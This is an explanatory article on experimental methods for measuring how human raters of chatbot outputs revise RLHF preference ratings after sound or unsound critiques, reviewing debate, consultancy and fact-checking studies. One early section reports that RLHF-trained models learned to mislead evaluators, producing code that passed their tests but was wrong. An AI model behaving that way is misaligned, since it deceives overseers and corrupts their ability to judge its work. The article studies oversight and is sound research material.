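# Measuring how human raters of AI outputs change their ratings after counter-arguments

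## What it means for a rater to update, and when updating is right

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge what the chatbots produce. A rater either picks the better of two outputs or scores a single output, and this verdict is called a preference rating. Developers use these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training a language model to give answers that people want. Raters make mistakes, which a colleague or another AI system can sometimes point out. An experiment has to measure how a rater responds to such an objection separately from how the rater should respond.

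### From ratings to a reward model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) outlines the usual pipeline. Developers start with a language model fine-tuned on example answers. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This second model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting raises r for the answers raters chose and lowers it for the ones they rejected. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high r.

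The preference dataset used in this process typically holds only the request, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. It doesn't record whether the rater would defend the rating under questioning or drop it at the first good objection, so both kinds of rating get equal weight in training the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the pipeline assumes raters already have stable preferences, which the rating task only records. They think this assumption is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but much less reasonable when the request is ambiguous or value-laden.

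Ratings that a rater would change after hearing an objection do harm because training rewards whatever earned them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. The students could write and run their own tests. They approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained with RLHF, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the trained model's programs passed every test the students wrote but were still partly wrong. The programming task used a stand-in for human ratings, rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. The evaluators' error rate also rose, from 40.8% to 48.2%, on a reading-comprehension task that used a reward model fitted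 to real human preferences.

Other work suggests why raters miss such errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors had little weight in overall quality scores and that crowdworkers caught fewer of them in assertively worded answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters also tend to skip the ends of answers and to re-read the answer they chose more than the one they rejected. A critique of the chosen answer could point out errors that the rater did not check for.

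The effect of bad labels depends on which labels are bad. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers halved only when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels that were the closest calls, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were the most clear-cut. Raters are presumably also easiest to move on close calls.

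### One request and two critiques

Take a request for a small program. A weather station sends a list of temperature readings for each day, and on days when the station is down the list is empty. The user wants a Python function that returns the day's highest reading. Answer A gives this code, with a friendly explanation of every line:

```
def highest(readings):
    top = readings[0]
    for r in readings:
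        if r > top:
            top = r
    return top
```

Answer B gives the same code but adds a check at the start that returns "None" for an empty list. It includes hardly any explanation. A rater reads both answers and prefers A. This first verdict is the pre-rating.

The rater now reads a critique, a written argument that an output is better or worse than the rater judged it. Suppose it reads: "The function starts from the first reading in the list. On a day when the station was down there is no first reading, so the program stops with an error." Its claims are true, and the user had mentioned such days. The critique is sound, meaning its claims are true and important enough to justify changing the rating.

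A different rater with the same pre-rating reads this instead: "The function starts from a fixed value and looks for a higher one. On a day when all readings are below zero it finds none, so the program returns the wrong temperature." This critique is similar to the first in length and tone, and programs that start from zero do have this bug. But Answer A starts from the first reading, so it handles negative numbers correctly. A critique is unsound if its claims are false, as here, or irrelevant, or too minor to justify a change. If the user had promised that no list would ever be empty, the first critique would have been true but still unsound.

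After the critique, the rater scores the same pair again, and this second score is the post-rating. The update is the difference between the two ratings, and it is positive when the rating moves in the direction the critique argued for. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a rater who moves from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" after a critique favouring B has an update of +2.

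Two kinds of critique and two responses make four outcomes:

| | Rater changes the rating | Rater keeps the rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound critique** (empty list) | Warranted updating | Stubbornness |
| **Unsound critique** (negative numbers) | Gullibility | Warranted resistance |

A study that reports only how often raters changed their minds has added the two cells of the left-hand column together. Some invented counts show what goes missing. Two raters each read 50 sound and 50 unsound critiques:

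| | Changes after sound critiques | Changes after unsound critiques | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning rater | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Undiscerning rater | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Both raters changed half their ratings, but only the first responded to whether the critique was right. The total also depends on the mix of sound and unsound critiques. The first rater changes 90% of ratings after sound critiques and 10% after unsound ones. With 90 sound critiques and 10 unsound ones, this rater makes 81 + 1 = 82 changes, the same total as a gullible rater who gives way to 82% of critiques whether or not they are sound. With 10 sound and 90 unsound, the first rater makes 9 + 9 = 18 changes and looks stubborn.

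The remedy is to report two rates. The hit rate is the share of sound critiques after which a rater changes their rating towards the critique, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for unsound critiques. The discerning rater has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the other rater has 50% for both. An analyst can use these rates to compute a rater's sensitivity to soundness (d') and general reluctance to change (c).

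Real annotators make both of these opposite errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examines people who check labels proposed by an AI system and can either leave a wrong label in place or change a right one. Annotators with a low opinion of AI made more corrections, including more needless ones, while those who liked AI missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but this may not hold elsewhere, because habitual distrust improves accuracy only when enough of the suggestions are wrong.

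### Replies, debate and consultancy

Before giving a final rating, the rater may see a rebuttal, which is a reply to the critique. A rebuttal to the claim about negative numbers could be a single line: on a day with readings of −5 and −9, the function starts at −5 and returns −5.

Researchers on AI oversight have studied debate and consultancy, which are more formal arrangements. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge, who then picks an answer. In a consultancy, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer, and in many versions the judge can ask questions. A rater who reads a critique with no reply is roughly in the position of a consultancy judge, and adding a rebuttal brings the situation closer to a debate.

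Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so always believing the consultant gives a judge 50% accuracy. For this reason, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) warns that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Still, the assigned side doesn't determine whether an argument is sound, because an advocate for the right answer can argue badly and an advocate for the wrong one can make several true points.

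### Movement, accuracy and cause

Experiments on how people change their minds often conflate whether the rating changed, whether it became more accurate, and whether the argument caused the change.

Movement is the easiest to measure because it requires only a rating before the counter-argument and one after. Measuring accuracy also requires a gold label, a verdict that the experimenter treats as correct. Ratings can move without any change in overall accuracy. For example, if 20 of 100 raters switch from the wrong answer to the right one and 20 others switch the opposite way, 40 ratings have changed but accuracy is the same.

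Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected the data needed to distinguish changes in judges' answers from changes in their accuracy. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read an exchange between AI advocates, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within chance. The debate group's starting point complicates the comparison because it was below the 50% expected from guessing. People with no firm view who answered afresh would have pulled that group's score up towards 50%, whatever they had read. The part of the gain above 50% is harder to explain by such guessing.

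Even a real gain in accuracy does not prove that raters responded well to the argument. In the weather example, B is the better answer, so a gullible rater who believes the false claim about negative numbers and switches to B ends up with a more accurate rating. Another rater might read the same claim, check it against the code, notice the empty-list problem unaided, and switch to B for that reason. The critique caused this second change by sending the rater back to the code, but the rater did not rely on its argument.

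Raters also change their ratings without seeing a critique. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden and no argument in between. Consistency was low where they had first called one answer only slightly better, so the experimenters tested models only on pairs where the first verdict had been "much better". The sample is tiny, but an experimenter who had shown critiques during those three days, and had assumed that ratings are otherwise stable, would have attributed a good deal of ordinary variation to the critiques. A re-rating control, in which raters judge an item twice with no critique, measures this variation so that the experimenter can subtract it.

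Asking raters why they changed their ratings is a poor substitute, because a rater's account of what was persuasive is weak evidence of what changed the rating. In a separate part of the label-reversal study, Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one the person had chosen. Participants explicitly objected in only 9% of these cases, and many wrote fluent justifications of a choice they had not made. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Participants also could not see the two responses side by side.

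### Where the evidence comes from

No published experiment appears to combine all the parts of the weather example: a preference pair, a critique known to be sound or unsound, and ratings before and after the critique. The three-day repeat has the pairs and the second rating but no critique. The swapped choices test whether people notice a substitution, but nobody gave those people counter-arguments.

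*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence on how raters update. Professional translators were asked to revise error marks on machine translations. They kept 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, but kept only 13% (Chinese-English) and 25% (English-German) of the false marks that the experimenters had planted. A planted mark is like an unsound critique given without reasons, and the raters were professionals, so these figures don't apply directly to crowdworkers choosing between two chatbot answers.

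Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had people rate a shopping chatbot's service, then rate it again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 for a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. This is good evidence that people revise some ratings when they learn the truth. But the buyers learned an outcome, which is more decisive than a critique they would have had to assess for themselves.

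The rest of the evidence comes from further afield:

- **Assisted fact-checking.** Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers judge single sentences from AI answers, some with help from an AI assistant. Showing the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely on it too much; search results and quoted evidence alone did better. Each sentence had a gold label and raters could look things up. A preference rater weighs whole answers, in which accuracy competes with tone, length and usefulness.
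- **Crowd labelling.** In MicroTalk, a system that Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, used as their point of comparison, workers answered a question, justified the answer, read another worker's counter-argument and reconsidered. Individual accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points, against 16.7 when workers who disagreed could argue in a live chat. The sequence is almost exactly the one in the weather example. The questions, however, had correct answers under written rules, which the workers in the live chats could cite at each other.
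- **Debate judging.** Judges usually choose between two factual answers and know that at least one advocate is arguing for a falsehood. Preference raters have no such warning.
- **Advice-taking and peer review.** In advice-taking experiments people estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and revise, often without any argument to assess. Peer reviewers do read arguments, but from authors who want a higher score, and there is seldom a gold label for the paper.
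- **Expert assessment of arguments.** For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts scored critiques, discussed large disagreements and could add a revised score while the original stayed on file. The discussion is between colleagues, at 5 to 15 minutes an item, which is a luxury in commercial annotation.

Unlike most of these settings, preference annotation often has no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, not counting cases where their preferences were only slight. Answer A's line-by-line explanation may help a beginner but be clutter to a professional, so a critique that calls it clutter is sound only relative to a stated standard of what the user needs.

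## Experiments that rate the same item before and after a critique

The most direct way to learn whether a critique changes a rater's rating is to ask for the rating before and after the critique. Researchers call this a pre-post design. It shows which way each person's rating changed, and a rater who is harsh both times doesn't distort the result.

### The procedure

With the weather-station program as the item, the experiment has four steps:

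1. The rater reads the request and both answers, picks a point on the scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. This is the pre-rating.
2. The rater reads a critique. To study changes of mind the critique has to oppose the pre-rating, so the experimenter either prepares one for each side or picks a side at random and accepts that some critiques will agree with the rater.
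3. The rater answers an easy question about the critique, which shows whether they read it.
4. The rater judges the same pair again on the same scale. This is the post-rating.

At step 4 the experimenter must decide whether to display the first answer. Raters who see it treat the task as a revision, which keeps their use of the scale steady but invites them to defend what they said. Hiding it makes the second judgment more independent of the first but adds random variation to the second rating. Blanking the screen for five minutes does little to hide the answer, because raters remember it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 of the original 31 pathology experts judged the same 20 tissue images again after two weeks, this time with an AI system's estimate alongside each image.

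### Three ways to score a change

The signed update is the change in a rater's rating, counted as positive when it moves towards the critique. It uses the whole scale, so it captures a shift from "A much better" to "A slightly better". Its average can understate how much individual raters moved, because shifts towards the critique cancel shifts away from it. The ends of the scale also limit the update, since a rater who already says "B slightly better" can move only one step further towards a critique that favours B.

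The reversal rate is the share of raters who switch sides. Studies should report it separately for switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and each rate depends on the denominator. If 20 of 100 raters start out right and 10 of them switch to the wrong answer, the right-to-wrong rate is 10% of all raters but 50% of those who started out right.

Research on advice-taking uses a third measure, the weight of advice:

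weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 40, hears an adviser say 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Rosbach and colleagues used a similar formula, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice. The two formulas give the same result as long as the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. If the person drops from 40 to 30 instead, the weight of advice is −0.5, and the negative sign correctly shows a move away from the advice. The other formula gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, which wrongly indicates partial agreement.

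Both formulas need a recommended score, and most critiques don't give one. For example, "The program stops with an error on an empty list" doesn't specify whether the rater should now call the answers equal or call B much better. A rater who goes from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" has a weight of 1 if the critic meant "B slightly better", and 0.67 if the critic meant "B much better". The experimenter could ask the critic to name a score, but a rater might then follow the score and skip the argument.

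The weight also varies with how far the advice is from the rater's own view, which a single average weight would conceal. In a regression on the pathologists' wrong final estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate 0.25 when the two were within 15 percentage points of each other. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The comparison is rough because the close cases had to meet extra conditions, such as the expert and the AI erring in the same direction.

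### A debate experiment with one exchange per judge

Carro and colleagues ran the pre-post design with 507 people recruited online, who chose between two statements. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Judges of this pair first said whether they believed humans had ever built supersonic passenger aircraft, and the researchers used these general beliefs to balance the groups. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three rounds of arguments, and judges completed an attention check before choosing again. Each person judged only one exchange, so no one could apply lessons from one to another.

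The 507 judges took part in five separate experiments. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 of them, and the consultancy result from another 80. Turning the published percentages back into people gives this:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
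| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Mean confidence | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |

Consultancy changed more minds (34 of 80, compared with 23 of 92) and raised confidence more. Comparing the methods only by these changes would have favored consultancy, even though it did not make judges more accurate.

These counts allow an estimate of how much of the debate group's rise from its low start could come from guessing. Suppose a share q of the judges ignored the debate and tossed a coin the second time, while the rest kept their answers. Expected accuracy is then 41.3% × (1 − q) + 50% × q. If every judge tossed a coin, about 46 would switch answers and accuracy would rise by 8.7 percentage points, about half of the 16.3 that Carro and colleagues observed. Only 23 judges switched, which fits q = 0.5 and a rise of 4.3 points, roughly a quarter of the observed rise.

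People who re-answer at random would also abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate. If the 23 people who switched had done so at random, nine or ten of them should have started out right, but only four did. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 0.6% of the time, so random re-answering is a poor explanation for the whole result.

Guessing better explains the changes among half of the judges, those who began with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance, and their switches look much like coin tosses. Of the 9 who were right, 2 switched, as did 13 of the 36 who were wrong. Accuracy among the judges with the true general belief rose from 62% to 70%, whereas guessing would have lowered it. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

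Two of the other experiments provide a better check. In these, 127 and 105 people read a debate and answered again before any group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105. Together with the first 92, they make 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Because they started so close to 50%, guessing can account for less than two points of the rise. Ten points is therefore a safer estimate of the gain than sixteen, which is the largest of the three results and comes from the group that started lowest.

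Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain expert verified them. They also kept only 507 of about 690 recruits, dropping those who failed the attention check or rushed. The results therefore describe people who read the arguments, and a commercial annotation project can't count on its raters to do that.

### COVID-19 claims and prior belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 68 judges, chosen by screening 650 people. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The judges answered true or false with a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with GPT-4o as debaters or as a lone consultant, and answered again. They could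 question the AI during the rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The judges' scores started above 50%, so guessing would have lowered them.

The table gives reversals as a share of all sessions. Some figures are calculated by subtraction from the totals that Rahman and colleagues published. The last column is their combined measure of confidence and correctness, which is positive when confidence shifts towards the truth.

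| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy | Shift towards truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 8.6% | 15.5% | 64.2% → 71.1% | +15.3 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% | 63.4% → 56.0% | −12.6 |
| Sceptical, debate | 10.6% | 17.6% | 62.0% → 69.0% | +14.6 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 14.9% | 19.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | +6.9 |

For mainstream judges, debate and consultancy corrected the same share of answers, so all of debate's advantage came from turning fewer right answers wrong. Mainstream judges who were wrong both times gained 20.0 points of confidence after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. Judges were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when their initial confidence was low. Among those who had been right with a confidence below 40, 40.7% switched to the wrong answer after consultancy, compared with 11.8% after debate.

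The consultancy sessions also come close to a test with sound and unsound critiques, because the consultant argued for the truth in only about half of them. When the consultant opposed the judge and was right, 74.7% of judges came round. When the consultant opposed the judge and was wrong, 50.7% did. Judges could evidently tell the difference, though not well. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often provoked resistance, which is hard to square with their counts: judges switched in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. (As with any assigned advocate, these are only rough stand-ins for a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.)

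Each person judged several claims, so the 896 sessions contain less information than sessions from 896 different people would. The researchers' tests on sessions appeared to give very strong evidence of a difference between debate and consultancy for mainstream judges. A model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person did not find clear evidence that the effect of prior belief differed between the two (p = 0.13).

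### Rating noise and the re-rating control

Neither experiment had a condition in which people answered twice without seeing a critique, so some of the changes they recorded may have happened anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

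Noise of this kind biases the result as well as making it less precise. A very high first score is often high partly by luck, and the second tends to be lower simply because the luck doesn't repeat, an effect called regression to the mean. Critiques usually target ratings that look too high or plainly wrong, and these would tend to move back toward the average even without a critique.

A re-rating control measures the drift. Suppose raters prefer Answer A on 400 pairs. On 200 of these, chosen at random, they read a critique favouring B, and on the other 200 they rate again after the same delay with no critique. The invented results are:

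| | Pairs | Switch to B | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Re-rating control | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Difference | | | 23 points |

The critique accounts for 23 percentage points of switching, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points if the pairs are independent. The same control can be used for both sound and unsound critiques. If sound critiques produce 35% switching and unsound ones 20%, subtracting the control's 12% leaves effects of 23 and 8 points. The effect of sound critiques is then nearly three times as large, although their raw switching rate is less than twice as high.

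The control group must have the same pre-ratings as the critique group. Suppose that, without a critique, raters who began at "A much better" drift half a step towards B, and raters who began at "B much better" drift half a step towards A. In a control group with equal numbers of each, the average drift is zero. If only raters who began at "A much better" received critiques, and they moved an average of 0.9 steps towards B, a comparison with this control group would attribute all 0.9 to the critiques, even though 0.5 was drift and only 0.4 was due to the critiques.

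Subtraction can estimate that about 24 of the 70 switchers would have switched anyway, but it can't identify them. It also assumes that a critique adds to the ordinary drift without changing it. Raters in the control group may also think less hard the second time because they have nothing new to read. Giving them a neutral text of the same length, such as a plain description of both answers, would correct for this.

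In 225 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the consultant happened to argue for what the judge already believed, so no one was arguing for a switch. Even so, 10.4% of the judges who had been right and 18.9% of those who had been wrong changed their answers. Some may have found the consultant unconvincing or learned something by asking questions, so these changes are not pure noise. But they suggest that a fair share of the reversals in such experiments is not caused by persuasion.

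### The wish to look consistent

People who have just given an answer may stick to it to avoid seeming fickle. This would make their rating changes smaller, and a control group that re-rates without seeing a critique can't remove the effect, because its members feel the same pressure. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call the first answer an "opinion anchor". Whether it anchors the second answer depends partly on timing.

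To test whether asking the outcome question before the treatment changes the measured effect, survey researchers have randomly varied whether people answer it beforehand. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found across six studies that asking first tended to give the same results with much more precision. Many researchers took this as a reason to ask first. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a similar test with 13,163 US adults and six classic experiments, on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food. They found that effects were slightly but consistently smaller when people answered more than once. A later version of the study, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments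 in Survey Research*, reports the same finding.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. According to figures they quote, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 1,000 people when asking once and between 200 and 600 when asking twice. They also varied the distance between the two questions and concluded that the design works even in very short surveys where the questions are close together. This is useful for annotation, where a critique normally follows the first rating immediately.

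I would expect the pull towards consistency to be stronger with critiques, however, so these results probably set a lower bound.

Nobody told the survey respondents that their first answer was wrong, but raters who read a critique are told this. Hiding the first answer helps, and so does telling raters beforehand that people often change their ratings on a second look, although saying so can itself push them to change. The surest check is to have some randomly chosen raters skip the pre-rating, as in the four-group design.

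Asking the same person about several critiques creates a related problem, carryover. A rater who has caught one critic in a false claim may distrust the next critic, even one whose critique is sound. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive the resulting bias when half the people get condition 1 first and the other half get condition 2 first. Averaging over both periods gives the true effect plus half the difference in average carryover between the two orders. Suppose sound critiques produce 30 points more switching than unsound ones, and that reading an unsound critique first cuts later switching by 10 points while reading a sound one first changes nothing. The pooled estimate is then 25 points.

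Experimenters often run a statistical test for carryover and pool the data if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe. In real data from Clifford and colleagues, they subtracted 0.20 scale points from one group's second answers to create an artificial carryover effect, and the test missed it. They advise experimenters to argue on substantive grounds that carryover is equal in both orders, and to report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

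### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Asking raters to rate an item again after a critique hints fairly strongly that their rating should change. Raters who want to be helpful, or who worry about their pay, may change their answer because they think they should. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It inflates updates, while the wish to be consistent shrinks them. The two effects can cancel out, so a reasonable-looking average update doesn't prove that either is absent.

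Unsound critiques written in the same style as the sound ones help control for raters who switch because they think they are supposed to. If this pressure adds 10 percentage points to switching after both kinds of critique, switching rates of 60% after sound critiques and 20% after unsound ones become 70% and 30%, and the difference stays at 40 points. The difference shrinks when the rate after sound critiques is already near 100%, because a rate of 95% can rise by only 5 points. Critiques that support the rater's first choice also help, because they make raters less likely to assume that the study is meant to change their answers. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges switched 14% of the time when the consultant agreed with them and 60% when the consultant disagreed. Being asked again was therefore not enough to make most judges switch, but some may still have deferred to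 whatever the consultant argued.

### What a pre-rating records

All these measures treat the pre-rating as the rater's opinion at the time. Wu's choice-blindness study raises doubts about how firmly raters hold that opinion. Wu secretly swapped four choices for each of 50 participants. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants objected to none. One participant had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, this participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

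Wu's claim that demand effects can't explain the result seems too strong. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap afterwards, as people would if they had noticed it and gone along with it, although the later questions may also have prompted the thought. Some justifications also fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, so those participants had retained something of their first judgment. Because Wu asked for reasons rather than a second rating, the study can't show how many people would have chosen differently if they had seen the pair again.

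In a pre-post experiment, showing raters their first answer may add to their resistance to critiques. A rater who reads "you preferred A" may start defending A because the screen attributes that choice to them, whether or not they remember making it. Experimenters can measure this effect by showing the first answer to a random half of the raters. They should also compute the change in rating from the stored ratings, never from the rater's recollection. Jordan and colleagues mention that in one of the earlier survey experiments, with 965 students, many people whose answers had changed reported that their opinions had not.

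### What the design can and cannot establish

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the final answers after debate and consultancy differed too little to distinguish from chance. Comparing those answers with the pre-ratings shows that 4 of 38 judges abandoned a right answer after debate, and 18 of 41 did after consultancy. For anyone deciding whether to show critiques to working raters, how often raters abandon right answers matters as much as the average effect.

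With a gold label, the design can measure which raters changed their ratings, in which direction, and whether the new ratings were more accurate. With a matched re-rating control, it can also estimate how much of the change the critique caused among people who had already committed to a rating. It can't show how raters would respond if they saw the critique before forming a view, as they would in any annotation tool that displays the critique alongside the answers. It also can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of re-checking the code, unless some raters get a prompt to re-check that contains no argument. In debate, the judge reads a reply along with each attack, so the gain could come from either.

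## Experiments that show the critique to some raters only

A between-subject, or post-only, design measures how a critique affects raters who see it before forming a view. The experimenter randomly splits raters into two groups, or arms. Both arms see the request and the two answers, but only one sees the critique. Because everyone rates only once, nobody has an earlier rating to defend, and nothing in the task implies that a second rating should differ from the first.

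### What the average effect measures

Each rater has two possible ratings of a pair, one with the critique and one without. The difference between them is the critique's effect on that rater, but the experimenter observes only one of the two. Random assignment makes the group that sees the critique and the group that doesn't similar on average in harshness, expertise and everything else. The mean rating in the group without the critique therefore approximates what the other group's mean would have been without it. Subtracting this mean from the mean of the group that saw the critique estimates the average treatment effect.

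You can't tell from the average which raters the critique moved, or how many. Suppose 60% of raters prefer Answer A without the critique and 45% prefer it with the critique. The critique may have moved 15% of raters from A to B and none from B to A, or it may have moved 55% from A to B and 40% from B to A. The share of raters whose preference changed could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Recruiting more raters estimates the 15-point difference more precisely but doesn't narrow that range.

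*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses experiments on AI advice. Where the same people answered before and after the advice, it counts how often those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Where different people answered with and without advice, individual changes can't be observed, so it estimates acceptance in each case from the difference between the groups. It records zero if the advised group moved away from the advice. This rule can make chance variation look like acceptance. If advice had no effect, but answers happened to shift 10% towards it in half the cases and 10% away in the other half, the average would be 5%. Cases in which the unadvised group already agreed unanimously with the AI also count as zero, which lowers the average.

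### A zero average with large changes behind it

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, provide a real example of opposite changes cancelling out. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense tests and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Crowdworkers rated how plausible a single answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some read an argument for the answer, some read one against it, and some read both. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. Five people rated each answer in each condition. For the condition without arguments, the researchers reused ratings from an earlier study.

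These are the mean ratings for the 50 questions from one of the tests, CommonsenseQA. The first row is calculated from the changes Palta and colleagues published.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Argument for | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Argument against | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

The arguments in favour lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.44 and raised those of wrong answers by 0.45, which nearly halved the gap between the two. These changes cancelled out, so the average rating over all answers changed by 0.0.

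Surprisingly, an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for the obvious, readers infer that it is less certain than they had thought. But the study reused earlier ratings for comparison, so the drop could also reflect a difference between raters. If the new raters avoided the ends of the scale more than the earlier ones did, right answers would fall and wrong ones would rise whatever anyone argued. Palta and colleagues reply that arguments against wrong answers lowered their already low ratings further, so a general drift to the middle can't fully explain the results. Such a drift could still have contributed. Comparisons among the new ratings avoid this problem, and they show that the direction of the argument mattered. Right answers scored 0.63 points higher with an argument for them than with one against, and wrong answers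 scored 0.90 higher.

The arguments against an answer most resemble critiques. They lowered the ratings of right answers by more than twice as many points as those of wrong answers, but wrong answers started closer to the bottom of the scale. As a share of the distance to the bottom, both fell by 32%. On the other test, Social IQA, right answers fell by 45% of that distance and wrong answers by 37%. So raters showed no sign here of giving more weight to critiques of answers that deserved them. This may be partly because the questions gave raters nothing to check, whereas a rater judging a program can run it. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs, which is true but hardly a reason to reject the answer.

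### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Testing whether critiques help therefore requires estimating the effects of sound and unsound critiques separately. Jain and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, did something close to this with an AI fact-checking assistant. They divided crowdworkers into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and gave nine of the groups different forms of help. Each person judged about 36 sentences from AI answers and could search the web. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

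For each sentence, the assistant ran web searches, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about every factual claim, gave verdicts on the claims and the whole sentence, and reported its confidence. One group of raters saw only the search results, and another also saw the quoted evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the reasoning (always with the evidence), the verdicts and the confidence score. The "debate" group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The last group had no help.

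| What the group saw | Accuracy overall | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

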